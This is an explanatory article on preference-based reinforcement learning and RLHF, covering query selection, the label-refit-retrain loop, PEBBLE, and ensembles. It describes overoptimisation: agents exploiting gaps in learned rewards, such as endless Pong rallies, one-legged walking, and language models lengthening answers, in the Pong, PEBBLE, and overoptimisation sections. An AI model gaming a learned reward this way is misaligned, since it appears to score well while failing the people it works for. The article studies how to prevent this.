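# Choosing which behaviours people compare: label-efficient preference learning guided by the current reward model

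## What is learned from comparisons, and why does it matter which ones are asked?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent on human judgements about pairs of its own behaviours. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that scores whatever the agent does, and the agent learns by trial and error to maximise its total score. For many tasks nobody knows how to write the rule. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should clean a table. The reward would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula will often favour behaviour that nobody wanted. But a person who watches two attempts can still tell which was better. Given enough of these judgements, a program can fit a reward function to them, and the agent can train on it as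 it would on a hand-written one.

The human effort in this method goes into answering comparisons. An agent may need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch, so people can judge only a small part of it. Christiano and colleagues collected judgements on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment. The choice of which part to judge matters because some answers are much more informative than others, and some give a lot of information about behaviour that is irrelevant to the finished agent.

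### The vocabulary, in two examples

The table-cleaning robot is the agent. At each moment it receives an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action, such as moving its arm. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions from one attempt, and a segment is a short clip of a trajectory, one to two seconds long in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues. A query is a pair of segments shown to a judge, who picks the better one, and the judge's answer is the label. The judge may be a person or a program standing in for one. The reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that scores each observation and action so that the scores predict the labels.

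A chatbot is a simpler case of the same scheme. The prompt is the observation, the whole response is the action, and the policy is the probability with which the language model gives each response to a prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several language models. The prompt asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The judge preferred the second answer. The query is the pair of responses, and the label is the judge's preference. The label doesn't include the reason for the choice, so only further labels can show whether the judge preferred the answer for the correct name or the careful wording.

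### From labels to a reward

The usual link between labels and reward is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Add up the reward that the reward model gives to every step of segment A and call the sum R(A), then do the same for segment B. The model puts the probability that the judge prefers A at

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)])).

The predicted probability that a person prefers one behaviour to another is a logistic function of the difference in their summed rewards. Equal sums give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

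To fit the reward model, a program compares these probabilities with the labels. Write p for the predicted probability that A wins, and let y be 1 if the judge chose A and 0 if the judge chose B. The cross-entropy loss for that label is

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

and training adjusts the reward model to lower the sum over all labels. A prediction of 0.98 costs 0.02 if the judge agrees and 4.0 if the judge does not, so a confident mistake pulls hard on the model. Christiano and colleagues let judges call two clips equally good, which sets y to one half, or decline to compare them, which drops the pair. They also assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, because people slip at a roughly constant rate even when the better clip is obvious.

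The 1952 form of the model gives every item its own score, so it can't score clips and responses that nobody has compared. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) traces current reward models to a later regression version, where the score depends on features of the item. One label then shifts the scores of many other items that share those features. A few hundred labels can therefore inform the scores of many unlabelled items, but scores for behaviour unlike anything in the labelled data are extrapolations.

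### What comparisons leave open

The formula depends only on the difference R(A) − R(B). If the same constant is added to the reward of every step, two segments of equal length gain the same amount, so no prediction changes. The zero point of the reward is therefore arbitrary, and Christiano and colleagues shift and rescale the learned reward to a mean of zero and a fixed spread. If judges compare a chatbot's responses only with other responses to the same prompt, even adding a different constant for each prompt leaves the predictions unchanged.

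This does no harm when all attempts last equally long. But if the robot can end an attempt early, a constant bonus per step encourages it to prolong the attempt, and a constant penalty encourages it to stop early. Comparisons between clips of different lengths would determine the constant. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that unlimited noisy comparisons between fragments of every length, including the empty fragment, determine the reward of every transition that the environment allows. Comparisons between complete trajectories determine less, and do not constrain the reward of situations that the agent cannot reach.

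Their analysis implies, oddly, that a judge's errors can help reveal the scale of the reward. Comparisons without errors reveal only the order of the segments, but errors that follow the Bradley-Terry formula also reveal the sizes of the gaps in reward, since a narrow gap produces more errors than a wide one. The result assumes errors of exactly that form and unlimited data, and no real judge supplies either, so the learned order is more trustworthy than the learned distances.

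Whether it is enough to know the order of outcomes depends on the task. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that a reward model need only preserve the correct ranking, which is plainly right for picking the best of several responses. The ranking is not enough when actions have uncertain results. Suppose one movement of the arm certainly wipes half the table, while another has an even chance of wiping all of it or breaking a glass. The order of those three outcomes does not determine which movement is better. Skalse and colleagues accordingly find that even errorless comparisons can be too ambiguous for computing an optimal policy in a random environment, though most other sources of reward data are adequate.

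### How much one label reveals

The Fisher information in an observation determines how precisely many such observations would estimate an unknown number, here the reward gap between two segments. The logarithm of the label's probability changes with the gap at the rate y − p, and the Fisher information is the variance of that rate, p(1 − p). The last column of the table converts this into the approximate number of independent answers on the same pair needed to reduce the standard error of the estimated gap to 0.5.

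| Reward gap | Probability p | Information p(1 − p) | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 226 |

A label on the widest gap carries about a fourteenth of the information in a label on an even pair. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares such a label to the result of a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's strength. If 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the fraction falls to about a fiftieth, because a surprising answer may then be random.

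The most evenly matched query is not always the best one. Two almost identical clips have a reward gap near zero, but their label provides almost no information. The reward model has to learn the weight of each feature. For a reward that is linear in its features, Liu and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both derive the information in one query as p(1 − p) multiplied by the outer product of the feature difference with itself, where p is the probability that the person prefers the first behaviour. A good query therefore pairs behaviours that differ a lot in what happens but only moderately in how good they are, such as a robot that wipes quickly and misses the corners and one that is slow and thorough.

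Nobody knows p before asking the judge, so a selection rule has to use the current reward model's estimate of it. If the model wrongly estimates p at 0.98 for some pair, the rule will skip that pair as uninformative, although the judge's answer would have exposed the error.

### Information about the wrong behaviour

Suppose the robot has four possible behaviours, with true rewards of 6 for wiping the whole table, 5 for wiping most of it, 1 for standing still and 0 for waving its arm. The two kinds of wiping differ by 1, and so do standing and waving, so a label on either pair carries the same 0.20 of information about that pair's gap. But the label on the wiping pair is more useful to the robot's owner, because once it is clear that wiping beats both standing and waving, the order of those two will never influence what the robot does.

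How much each label is worth depends on what the reward model is for, and three aims are easy to run together.

One aim is a reward model that is accurate everywhere, in which case both labels count equally. This aim is right when people will reuse the reward model in circumstances they cannot foresee, such as when they train a robot in simulation and then run it in a real kitchen. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) object to it as a default in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, because methods that try to determine every parameter of the reward treat them all as equally important, including those that affect only a few trajectories, and so use queries on distinctions that make no difference to the task.

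A more modest aim is a reward model that is accurate on the behaviours the policy produces. A label's usefulness then changes during training. At the start, the robot may only stand or wave, and a label comparing those two behaviours gives the learning algorithm a direction in which to improve the policy. The same label is no longer useful once the robot has learned to wipe.

The third aim, finding the best behaviour, requires the least accuracy from the reward model. The model can rank standing below waving, or misestimate how much better wiping is than either, as long as it ranks wiping the whole table highest. However, the best behaviour may be one that the current policy never produces, so finding it may require queries about such behaviour. As Ellis and colleagues note, many different reward parameters share the same best trajectory, so a search for that trajectory can stop well before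 the parameters are known.

The visitation distribution makes "where the policy goes" precise. For a policy π acting over H steps, let d(s, a) be the expected fraction of those steps that the agent spends in state s taking action a. The expected total reward of the policy is then

J(π) = H × Σ d(s, a) r(s, a),

with the sum running over all states and actions. Replace the true reward r by a learned reward that is off by e(s, a), and the estimate of J(π) is off by H × Σ d(s, a) e(s, a). An error in a state that the policy never visits has no effect on the estimate for that policy. A small error in a state that the policy visits constantly may ruin it. For a chatbot the corresponding distribution is the frequency of each prompt times the probability of each response to it.

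Coverage is how well the labelled data represent the behaviour that people will rely on the reward model to score. It can be measured by dividing how often the policy produces a behaviour by how often that behaviour appears in the labelled data. If the trained robot spends 20% of its time near the edge of the table and only 1% of the labelled footage shows it there, the ratio is 20. If no footage shows it there, the ratio is infinite and the reward model's score for that region is based only on extrapolation. Coverage that is good for one policy can be poor for the next, because training changes how often the policy produces each behaviour.

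The agent's choices depend on the reward model, which complicates the advice to ignore behaviour that the agent will never choose. An agent trained on a model that overrates arm-waving will wave its arm, so labels that mark arm-waving as bad matter even if they seemed irrelevant. Bad behaviour needs enough labels to keep it ranked below good behaviour, but bad behaviours do not need to be ranked finely against each other.

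### Where the idea came from

The early work came from robotics. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) were interested in swarms, where people can recognise good group behaviour but cannot write a reward for the single robot. Their robot demonstrated a policy, an expert ranked it against earlier ones, and a program fitted an estimate of policy value to the rankings and searched for the next policy to demonstrate. They described each policy by the fraction of time the robot spent in each of a set of sensor-and-motor states, which is effectively an estimated visitation distribution. In a simulated maze, the robot reached its goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 when the expert's rankings guided the search directly. A year later, in *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) stated that their primary goal was a competent policy and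 that an accurate estimate of its value was only a means to it. They chose each new demonstration by the value of the better of the candidate and the best demonstration so far, averaged over the value functions that fitted the rankings. On two small simulated problems, the method needed about 15 rankings to match one that started from an expert's own demonstration. In both papers' experiments, a program played the expert.

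In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) had an expert compare pairs of short clips that began in the same state, instead of giving whole demonstrations. Christiano and colleagues later used a very similar format in their deep-learning system. With an automated expert, 50 selected queries did as well as more than 500 random ones on Mountain Car, in which a weak engine must rock a car out of a valley. Random queries on this task tended to show two nearly identical clips. Selection barely helped on two other tasks. One was so easy that 25 random queries were enough. The other was balancing a bicycle, and the experimenters had already restricted all queries to nearly upright starting positions, because from most others no policy could save the bicycle and the clips looked alike. In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering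 and colleagues (2014) returned to numerical ratings, reasoning that a comparison conveys only one bit, and worked with a real robot hand and a human expert. They argued that rating only the initial policy's attempts would not be enough, because these would include no good examples to learn from, so they developed the policy and the reward model together. In three trials of 150 grasps each, the robot learned to lift a weighted box with 6, 12 and 27 ratings. The trial with 27 ratings needed more because a thumb joint failed partway through. Grasps that had earned high ratings stopped working, and the robot's new attempts were unlike any that had been rated, which led to a burst of new queries.

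## How do asking, refitting and retraining feed one another?

Preference-based reinforcement learning runs as a loop. New labels change the reward model, the new reward model changes the policy, and the new policy changes which behaviours people label next. For example, a judge can compare two ways of wiping a table only after training on earlier labels has taught the robot to wipe.

### One turn of the loop

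1. The agent acts under its current policy, and a program stores the trajectories.
2. The program cuts segments from these trajectories and pairs them, at random or by a selection rule. Policy-aligned queries, for instance, use only the policy's most recent behaviour.
3. A judge compares the two segments in each pair.
4. The program adds the new labels to the old ones and refits the reward model to all of them.
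5. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more reward from the refitted model. The next pairs come from the changed policy.

Researchers usually call the language-model version reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) divides each round into fitting the reward model to the labels, updating the policy to raise the reward, and sampling new pairs of responses from the updated policy. The update often includes KL regularisation, a penalty on the statistical distance between the trained policy π and the reference policy π_ref from which training began. To compute the KL divergence, take the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) for each response y to a prompt x, and average it over the responses that the trained policy gives. Training then maximises

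average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where a larger β keeps the policy closer to its start. The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use to simulate training:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β).

Retraining multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward model's score. The queries therefore shift towards responses the reward model rates highly, even if the program pairs responses at random.

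The robot's four behaviours show how strong the effect can be. Their true rewards were 6, 5, 1 and 0. Suppose the starting policy almost never wipes, β is 1, and each attempt counts as one response. The table gives the percentage of attempts for each behaviour before training, after training on accurate scores, and after training on a reward model whose only error is a score of 7 for waving.

| Behaviour | Before training | Accurate scores | Waving scored at 7 |
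|---|---|---|---|
| Wipes whole table | 1 | 34.5 | 0.7 |
| Wipes most of it | 4 | 50.8 | 1.1 |
| Stands still | 45 | 10.5 | 0.2 |
| Waves its arm | 50 | 4.3 | 98.0 |

Before training, one random pair in 1,250 compares wiping the whole table with wiping most of it. After training on accurate scores, about one random pair in three does. The robot's owner now needs this comparison, and random sampling provides it without a selection rule.

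The last column shows how the loop exposes an error. The judge now sees plenty of waving, but most random pairs show two attempts at it, and only about 4% compare waving with another behaviour. Only those few labels can lower waving's score relative to the other behaviours. If one clip in every pair came from the starting policy instead, half the pairs would make that comparison.

Underrated behaviour gets no such correction. If the reward model scored wiping at −5, the robot would wipe even less than it did at the start, and the judge would hardly ever see it. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* raises the same problem for language models. Ordinary sampling relies on random variation in the model's responses, so it may never produce the best response if the policy gives that response a very small probability.

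### The 2017 system

Christiano and colleagues brought this loop to deep reinforcement learning, with acting, asking and refitting running in parallel as separate processes. The reward model was an ensemble of three neural networks, each trained on its own random resample of the labels, and the agent's reward was the average of their normalised outputs. To choose queries by disagreement sampling, the program drew ten candidate pairs for every pair a person would see, had each network predict the judge's choice on each candidate, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation, since the ideal query would be the one whose answer is expected to improve the agent most.

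The timing of the labels mattered as much as their selection. On the simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons showed a randomly initialised policy, before any training. On Atari games the first 500 did, and the reward model trained on them for 200 passes before the agent began to learn, to reduce the risk that an untrained reward model would push the agent into a bad policy for good. After that the label rate fell. On the robots it was proportional to

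2 million / (T + 2 million)

after T timesteps, so it had halved by 2 million steps and fallen to a quarter by 6 million. The schedule is a compromise between a good reward model at the start and labels on the new situations that the agent reaches later.

Christiano and colleagues also removed clues that could have revealed the goal without any labels. In the standard versions of several robot tasks, an attempt ends when the robot falls, which the learning algorithm can use as a signal that falling matters. They replaced this early ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. In the games, they covered the score with a black patch.

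On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human labels did nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. With 1,400 labels from a scripted judge, agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward was higher for behaviour that usually leads to success later. Human labels were between half as useful as scripted ones and equally useful, depending on the task. But on Ant, a four-legged robot, agents did better with human labels, apparently because people were instructed to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

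The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human labels. With 3,300 labels from a scripted judge, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and BeamRider, but they never caught up on Breakout and Space Invaders. Human labels usually did about as well as 40% fewer scripted ones. Christiano and colleagues listed several possible reasons, including the contractors' uneven work rate, which could concentrate labels on whatever the agent was doing while someone was labelling. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, progress was irregular because a single contractor departed from the usual schedule.

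The system also learned behaviours for which no reward function existed. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 queries, which took less than an hour to answer. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 queries, and a car in a racing game learned to keep level with the traffic from about 1,300. The researchers answered these queries themselves. They estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing in one Atari run, and concluded that reducing the number of labels further already brought diminishing returns. This conclusion holds for clips that an untrained person can judge in three to five seconds, but expert judgements of long answers cost far more.

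### Taking the 2017 system apart

Christiano and colleagues then changed one component at a time, with a scripted judge giving 700 labels per robot task and about 5,500 per game. Replacing disagreement sampling with random queries improved results on some tasks, so the system did not depend on that selection rule to work.

Shortening the clips to single frames made each label much less useful on the robot tasks. Longer clips were more informative per label but less informative per frame, and people needed some time to understand even a very short clip. The researchers therefore used the shortest clips for which judging time grew in proportion to length. Another variant fitted the reward model to each clip's true total reward instead of to comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, where the size of the reward varies widely, but neither method was consistently better on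 Atari. The researchers also tried using one reward network instead of three and removing a penalty on large network weights.

One variant collected every label at the start of training. It performed poorly because the reward model had learned only part of the true reward, and the agent then pursued that part alone. In Pong, where two paddles knock a ball back and forth, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. This is probably because an untrained player loses many points and wins few, so early clips contain plenty of evidence that missing the ball is bad but little about how to beat the opponent, and a reward model fitted to them may score an endless rally as highly as a win.

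This experiment is strong evidence for the loop because it changed when the labels were collected but kept their number almost the same. If people had kept labelling after the agent learned to rally, they could have compared dull rallies with winning shots. Labels from the start of training could hardly include that comparison.

### PEBBLE: better first queries and reusable experience

An agent that begins with random movements gives people little to judge. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, dealt with this by letting the agent explore before anyone answered a query. For the first 10,000 steps it earned an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states,

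r(s) = log(distance from s to its k-th nearest neighbour among the stored states).

The agent gets the most reward for reaching states far from any it has seen so far, so it learns to move in varied and fairly coherent ways. The first clips people see therefore differ in ways they can evaluate.

PEBBLE also changed how the agent uses past experience. Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, which learn from the current policy's behaviour and then discard it. An off-policy algorithm keeps old experience in a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly. This saves many interactions, but in preference-based learning the stored rewards go out of date every time the reward model changes. An early clip of arm-waving, for example, might still have the high score that an early reward model gave it. PEBBLE therefore recomputes the reward of every stored step after each refit, so new labels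 also change what the agent learns from old experience.

On simulated walking and running tasks, the program paused every 20,000 steps to ask a batch of queries. On two of the tasks, it asked 140, 70 or 40 queries per batch for total budgets of 1,400, 700 or 400, so each budget covered ten sessions. On the third, a four-legged walker, the batches were half as large. By default, the program chose pairs whose predicted preference was closest to even.

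With 1,400 labels from a scripted judge, PEBBLE performed as well as the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues compared it with their own version of the 2017 method, rebuilt on a newer on-policy algorithm. With 1,400 or 2,100 labels, that version performed worse than its algorithm did with the true reward. Because the two systems used different learning algorithms, the comparison does not show how much of PEBBLE's advantage came from better use of labels and how much from faster learning in general. These effects are hard to separate when training and labelling alternate, because an agent that improves faster between labelling sessions has better behaviour to show at the next one.

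Tests of PEBBLE's separate parts are more informative. On the four-legged walker with 1,400 labels, relabelling the stored experience improved performance significantly, and exploring before the first query improved it further. Adding the exploration phase to the rebuilt 2017 method also helped on two of the three tasks, so its benefit does not depend on the rest of PEBBLE.

Robot-arm tasks needed many more labels. The budgets were 2,500 to 10,000 for closing a drawer, opening a window or a door, and pressing a button, 25,000 for opening a drawer, and 50,000 for sweeping an object into a hole. A scripted judge can practically supply that many, but a person taking three to five seconds per answer would need 40 to 70 hours to give 50,000 labels.

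The budgets for human judges were much smaller. The researchers taught a cart to swing a pole with 50 queries and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. They taught Hopper to do a backflip with 50, compared with 900 in the 2017 experiment. In both studies the researchers compared the behaviours themselves and assessed the result by eye, so the eighteenfold difference is only a rough guide. With another 200 queries they taught a two-legged robot to walk on both legs. A robot that moved on only one leg had received top scores under the hand-written reward for that task.

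### Overoptimisation

In both the one-legged walk and the endless Pong rallies, the agent scored well on a reward that left something out. When the reward is a learned model, further training often raises the score from that model while true quality levels off or falls, which is called overoptimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) explains that a policy trained against a fixed reward model usually improves for a while, then often gets worse as its score keeps rising.

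Measuring it with people would take a huge number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the human judge. It labelled pairs of responses, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from the labels. The researchers then optimised a language model against a small reward model and followed the large one's score. They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. In best-of-n sampling, where a program draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the true gain followed

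R(d) = d(α − βd),

and under reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

These α and β are fitted, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. Halving β doubles both the distance and the height of the peak. Larger reward models had smaller β.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to drift, as training moves the policy towards responses that the labelled data cover poorly. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the labelled data, the reward model may score every longer answer higher, and the policy will then lengthen its answers well past the point where length helps. New labels on the overlong answers can correct this, but they do much less to reduce ordinary noise in the scores, which makes any selected response look somewhat better than it is. In the formula,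 noise affects α, and drift mostly affects β.

More labels also help, but slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the judge's choices little better than chance. Training on the same labels four times instead of once did not change the final quality, while using four times as many labels improved it substantially. For Christiano and colleagues, 700 comparisons were enough because their robots' true rewards were simple formulas of distances, positions and speeds.

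Aouad and colleagues have since measured how much a policy can gain from a fixed set of labels. They proved that, in an idealised model, the best achievable gain grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. They then trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a simulated judge with 70 billion parameters. The square root of log M fitted the peak gains of their smallest reward model with an R² of 0.992, but log M fitted nearly as well, at 0.990. M and its square root fitted far worse. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, going from 600 labels to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

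That law assumes that someone picks all the pairs in advance, knowing nothing about their rewards. The loop breaks this assumption because earlier answers influence which pairs come next. Whether this allows much faster progress depends on the idealised model's other assumption, that the reward of each response is independent of all the others. If so, a good response gives no hint of where to find a better one, and asking in rounds would help little. But a robot that has learned to wipe most of the table is much closer to wiping all of it than one that waves its arm. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work.

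Gao and colleagues did work out what their own formula implies for repeated refitting. Suppose the policy covers its total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. One round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k rounds together gain

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The benefit of refitting is the last term, β × d × log k. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added together. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption over several rounds.

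Another defence is to score doubtful responses cautiously. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same 46,000 prompts and gave the policy either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. They made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among human judges. With a KL penalty of 0.01, both rules prevented overoptimisation in reinforcement learning. A single reward model needed a KL penalty twenty times as large and lost a good deal of performance. Within the loop, however, a policy that avoids responses on which the reward models disagree also gives the judge fewer of them to label, and those labels could have settled the disagreement.

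### What to keep from one round to the next

After each batch of labels, researchers have to decide whether to keep the old labels and whether to restart the reward model and the policy from scratch. The systems for robots and games mostly kept all their labels and continued training the same reward model and policy, as PEBBLE did. Christiano and colleagues also continued training the same networks, but on Atari they refitted the reward model only to the latest 3,000 labels, so that new answers would keep enough weight. After 5,500 labels, for example, the newest 500 make up 9% of the full set but 17% of the latest 3,000.

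Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared several of these choices in language models. They ran four rounds, each with 1,000 instructions, and paired two responses to each instruction as one query. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human judge. In each round, they trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They ran most variants with eight random seeds and scored the policies on 2,000 instructions not used in training.

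Pooling the labels from every round worked better than training only on the newest 1,000 or on 1,000 sampled across all the rounds. Its advantage was clearest between 50 and 200 nats of KL divergence (a nat is the unit when the logarithm is natural). By the fourth round, pooling gave the reward model 4,000 labels against 1,000 for the alternatives, so its advantage may come from the amount of data as much as from the variety. But every option drew on the same 4,000 answers from the judge, so pooling takes more computing but no more human time. That makes it the natural choice when labels are scarce. The 2017 limit of 3,000 makes sense only when old labels would otherwise outweigh the new ones.

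The variant that uses only the newest labels provides the cleanest evidence that fresh labels are better. In both the first and fourth rounds, the reward model learned from 1,000 labels and the policy started from the same base model. The main difference was that the fourth-round labels were for responses from a policy that had already been trained. Beyond about 200 nats, the first-round policy collapsed to true scores below zero, while the fourth-round policy stayed above zero. The study has no run that collects all 4,000 labels at the start, so it doesn't show how much better the loop is than a single batch of the same size.

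Wolf and colleagues also tried carrying information forward through old reward models instead of old labels. Averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, or averaging their network weights, did about as well as using the latest model alone. With the larger reward models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score did much better and came close to pooling the labels by the fourth round. Every variant trained each new reward model from the same base, so the study does not show whether continuing to train the previous one would be better or worse.

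The choice of starting policy made a large difference. The most robust option was to begin every round from the base model, which had learned from example answers but had never been trained with a reward model. Continuing from the latest policy was the least reliable. That policy overoptimised in the second round and did not recover, and its average true score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Moving the starting point only part of the way towards the latest policy each round gave steady improvement on average, but runs that had overoptimised badly still did not recover.

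Wolf and colleagues give several reasons. A policy carried over from the previous round starts far from the base model and moves further away each time. Its responses also become less varied, because long training concentrates probability on a few kinds. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the policy still produces. If those exploit an old flaw in the reward model, correcting the flaw may lower their scores without leading the policy to try anything better. The loss of variety also makes the queries worse, because they then pair nearly identical responses.

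Returning to the base model discards the flawed behaviour but keeps the labels that exposed it. When the new policy drifts towards the same flaw, the reward model has already been trained on examples of it. However, each round has to repeat the earlier progress, which limits how far the policy can get in a fixed number of steps. For a language model, this only takes more computation. A physical robot would have to repeat real movements, and restarting might take it away from the situations in which its owner most needs labels.

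For most variants, the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. This loosely resembles the shrinking benefit in Gao and colleagues' formula, but the formula describes a policy that continues from round to round, whereas the best variant here restarted its policy each round. The plateau may also be due to the models' small size. Because the result comes from one set-up with a simulated judge, three rounds may not be the right number elsewhere.

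### When refitting does not correct the error

Refitting corrects the reward model only if the model can represent what the judge prefers. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study what happens when it can't. A small network may be unable to lower its score for one kind of bad response without changing its scores for other responses. The policy then moves towards whatever the model now overrates, and the next labels are for those responses. The paper's analysis shows that ordinary training ignores how the policy's responses change the reward model's later scores by becoming its training data.

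In a simulation with a ten-dimensional action and a known true reward, the reward model had two hidden layers of 32 units and learned from only the 50 most recent examples. The policy first moved towards the best action and then drifted away from it, despite 4,000 rounds of refitting. Drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and larger reward models could improve the outcome substantially. The simulation used numerical ratings rather than comparisons, though Gauthier and colleagues extend the mathematics to comparisons.

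One proposal adds a correction to the reward during policy training. The correction lowers the reward for a response that the reward model currently overrates, if training on that response would change its score a lot. One version uses the judge's preferences to measure the overrating. Another needs no extra answers because it marks down responses whose scores fell in the reward model's latest refit.

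They tested both on a language model with 1 billion parameters. Another model judged the results against those of ordinary repeated training on 817 questions. The version that used the judge's preferences won 63% of the comparisons that were not ties. The version without extra answers won 55% (242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties). The second figure is the relevant one for saving labels, and it shows a small advantage in a single small experiment. Using a larger reward model is the simpler precaution, since it requires no further answers from people, and it also reduced overoptimisation in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

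## Does asking where the reward model is unsure save labels?

After each round of training, a program has thousands of clips to choose from but can show people only a few pairs. The most common selection rule picks the pairs for which the reward model is least confident about which clip a person will prefer. Compared with choosing pairs at random, this sometimes improves the reward model a lot, but often makes no difference. The result depends largely on what kind of uncertainty the program measures and whether people can see the difference between the selected clips.

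### Doubt about the reward and noise in the judge

With a single reward model, the simplest rule is to select pairs whose predicted probability p is near 0.5, as PEBBLE did by default. Researchers call this entropy sampling, because the entropy of the answer,

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. But p can be near 0.5 for two reasons. The clips may really be equally good, so that the judge's choice is a coin toss and even a perfect reward model would predict 0.5. Or the labels so far may leave open which clip is better, and only then does another answer help.

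Several reward models together can separate these cases. Suppose that M models all fit the existing labels, that model i predicts p_i for a given pair, and that the average prediction is p̄. Disagreement sampling selects the pairs with the largest variance,

disagreement = (1/M) Σ (p_i − p̄)².

Another rule selects the pairs with the largest expected information gain,

information gain = h(p̄) − (1/M) Σ h(p_i).

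The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if we knew which reward model was correct, so it measures noise in the judge. The difference is the mutual information between the answer and the reward model's parameters, which equals the expected reduction in uncertainty about those parameters. This difference is easier to compute from uncertainty about the answer, which has two possible values, than from uncertainty about thousands of parameters.

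Suppose four reward models predict how often a judge would prefer the first of two clips of the table-cleaning robot. All of the last four columns except the variance are in bits.

| Pair | Predictions | h(p̄) | Judge noise | Information gain | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses left corner or right corner | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow and thorough or fast and careless | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
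| Long strokes or short strokes | 0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Wipes around a cup or knocks it over | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

Entropy sampling rates the first three pairs equally, although the answer about corners cannot favour any model over another. Variance and information gain both put the second pair first, but information gain ranks the cup pair above the strokes pair, while variance mostly ignores the rare but decisive answer about the cup and ranks them the other way round. The judge has about an 11% chance of preferring the knocked-over cup, and that answer would raise the fourth model's probability from 25% to 93%. An answer about strokes only moves each model from 25% to 35% or 15%. However, if judges answer at random 10% of the time, the surprising answer may be a slip, and the information gains for the two pairs become nearly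 equal, at 0.11 and 0.10 bits.

### Optimal experimental design

If the reward is linear in known features, a program can calculate its uncertainty without an ensemble. Write z for the difference in features between the two clips. Each label adds p(1 − p) zzᵀ to an information matrix H, and the estimated reward gap of any pair then has a variance of roughly zᵀH⁻¹z. The D-optimal criterion selects the queries that maximise the determinant of H, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible reward weights. One more query multiplies the determinant by

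1 + p(1 − p) zᵀH⁻¹z,

so a program that adds one query at a time picks the pair with the most uncertain gap, discounted for noise in the judge.

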